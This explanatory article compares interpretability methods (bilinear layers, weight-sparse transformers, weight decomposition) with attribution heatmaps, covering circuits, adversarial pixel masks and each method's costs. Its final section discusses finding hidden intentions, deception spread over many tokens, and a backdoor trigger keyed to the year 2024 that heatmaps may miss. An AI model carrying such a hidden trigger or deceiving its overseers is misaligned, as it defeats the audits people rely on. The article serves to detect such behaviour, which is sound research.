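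The weights also revealed a fault in some networks, which relied on stray pixels near the edge of the image. Pearce and colleagues used this to design a mask of edge pixels that made a network misread digits, and they didn't need to run the network to find the mask. This is good evidence that the patterns affect the output. It also describes the network's behaviour on digits in general, which an attribution for one image doesn't.

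Pearce and colleagues also studied a six-layer language model trained on simple children's stories. One feature in its fourth layer raised the probability of words like "good" after a negation. The weights showed that it responded to a combination of two kinds of input features, one for words like "not" and one that favoured words like "bad". Neither kind had much effect alone. Two eigenvectors predicted the feature's activation with a correlation of 0.66, which leaves more than half of its variance unexplained. Pearce and colleagues say they picked this example by hand. Across a broader sample that included models with up to 16 layers, two eigenvectors predicted most features with a correlation above 0.75, measured only when the feature was active.

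### What bilinear layers cost

This analysis can't be applied directly to an ordinary model, because the model must either be built with bilinear layers from the start or have existing layers replaced by them with further training. In Pearce and colleagues' tests, bilinear models performed as well as standard ones after equal training time but slightly worse when trained on equal amounts of data. *Preserving Bilinear Weight Spectra with a Signed and Shrunk Quadratic Activation Function* (2025) reports that bilinear layers sometimes perform worse than the best standard layers, and proposes a nonlinear function to close the gap while keeping the weights interpretable.

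The method also still needs activations. In the digit network, each output stands for a digit, but in a deeper language model, researchers have to choose which directions inside the network to explain. Pearce and colleagues took both the input and output features from sparse autoencoders, which learn recurring patterns from activations on a large collection of text. The weights then show how these features interact, but the choice of features depends on the text.

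*When Are Two Networks the Same?* (2026) extends the idea to attention. It combines bilinear layers with bilinear attention, so that a single tensor describes a whole transformer and researchers can compare networks through their tensors. The full tensor is too large to write out for a deep network, so the method works with smaller pieces. *Tensor Methods for Language Models* (2026), a survey, counts only three substantive works on interpretability, including the one on bilinear layers.

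### Setting most weights to zero

In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) keep the usual nonlinear functions but remove connections by setting all but the largest weights to zero after each training step. In their sparsest models, about one weight in 1,000 is nonzero.

They trained the models on Python code and looked for the smallest set of units that could perform each of 20 simple tasks, fixing all other units at their average activation. These circuits were about one-sixteenth the size of those in ordinary models with the same overall performance.

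The circuit for closing a string with the matching quotation mark has 12 nodes and 9 connections. One neuron detects an opening quotation mark of either kind, and another is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one. At the end of the string, an attention head uses the first neuron to find the opening mark and copies the value of the second, which selects the correct closing mark.

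Another circuit counts nested brackets by averaging a bracket signal over all the preceding tokens. Gao and colleagues inferred that a long list should dilute the signal and cause mistakes. Long lists did cause mistakes, both in this model and in ordinary models of similar ability. A heatmap for a short list could have highlighted the correct brackets without giving any reason to expect this failure.

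This approach also requires a special model. Gao and colleagues call weight-sparse models extremely inefficient to train and run, and had trouble keeping them interpretable beyond tens of millions of non-zero weights. A researcher needed about a day for each of the three circuits they studied in detail. They also tried training a sparse model to imitate an ordinary one layer by layer, but the results are preliminary.

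*Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) tested weights one at a time. It found that a substantial share of the non-zero weights in sparse models had an interpretation that the tests supported, a far larger share than in an ordinary model.

### Splitting up the weights of an ordinary model

Bushnaq and colleagues divide the weights of ordinary models into simpler parts that add up to the original weights. Each part detects one direction in a layer's input and writes one direction to its output. They train the parts so that the model needs as few of them as possible for each token, and so that removing any combination of the others barely changes the output.

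Testing combinations matters because parts can cancel each other out. If one part adds 5 to a logit and another subtracts 5, removing both leaves the logit unchanged, even though each contributed to it. To catch this, the training procedure searches for the most harmful combination of supposedly unnecessary parts.

They applied the method to a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters and found about 10,000 active parts, of which an average token needs 205. They then built an attribution graph for the model's prediction of ">" after "< u , v". When they removed all the supposedly unnecessary parts together, a graph with 14 parts was enough to make the correct prediction. When they instead removed the most harmful combination of those parts, the same 14-part graph failed completely. For the same prediction two tokens earlier, after "< u", the graph that passed the harder test had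 162 parts. A circuit's small size may therefore depend on how researchers tested it, much as a heatmap's score depends on how they fill in the missing pixels.

The decomposition isn't complete either. With only the necessary parts running, the model performed about as well as the original had after 8% to 12% of its training. A longer search for harmful combinations of parts also broke the model. The researchers edited one part by hand so that the model turned many emoticons into a surprised face, but they chose an easy case, and conventional fine-tuning on 947 examples worked better.

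A set of weights can also be divided into parts in many ways. *Weights Read and Write Features* (Cao, Pruinelli and Thai, 2026) narrows the choice by tying each part to the activation features it reads or writes, and demonstrates this on Qwen-3-8B, a much larger model. As with bilinear layers, the analysis of the weights relies on features found in the activations.

### Triage and first audits

Barez and colleagues conclude that attribution helps with triage, debugging and initial audits but is "insufficient" on its own for explaining internal computation. They recommend studying mechanisms to find hidden intentions, show that a model lacks a capability, or give guarantees about untested inputs.

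They don't claim that current methods can meet all these needs. A study of mechanisms may find one pathway and miss others, and it takes much more time and computing power. Knowing which part produces a behaviour also doesn't guarantee that changing that part will control the behaviour. Most circuit methods explain a single token, while a plan or a deception can extend over many tokens.

The choice of method therefore depends on the fault. A developer who suspects a visible tag on an X-ray can usually check within minutes, using a heatmap and an edited copy of the image. Finding a trigger like the year 2024 is harder, because a heatmap for a prompt from 2023 may show no sign of it. Looking inside the model could help, but only if researchers can recognise the relevant mechanism.
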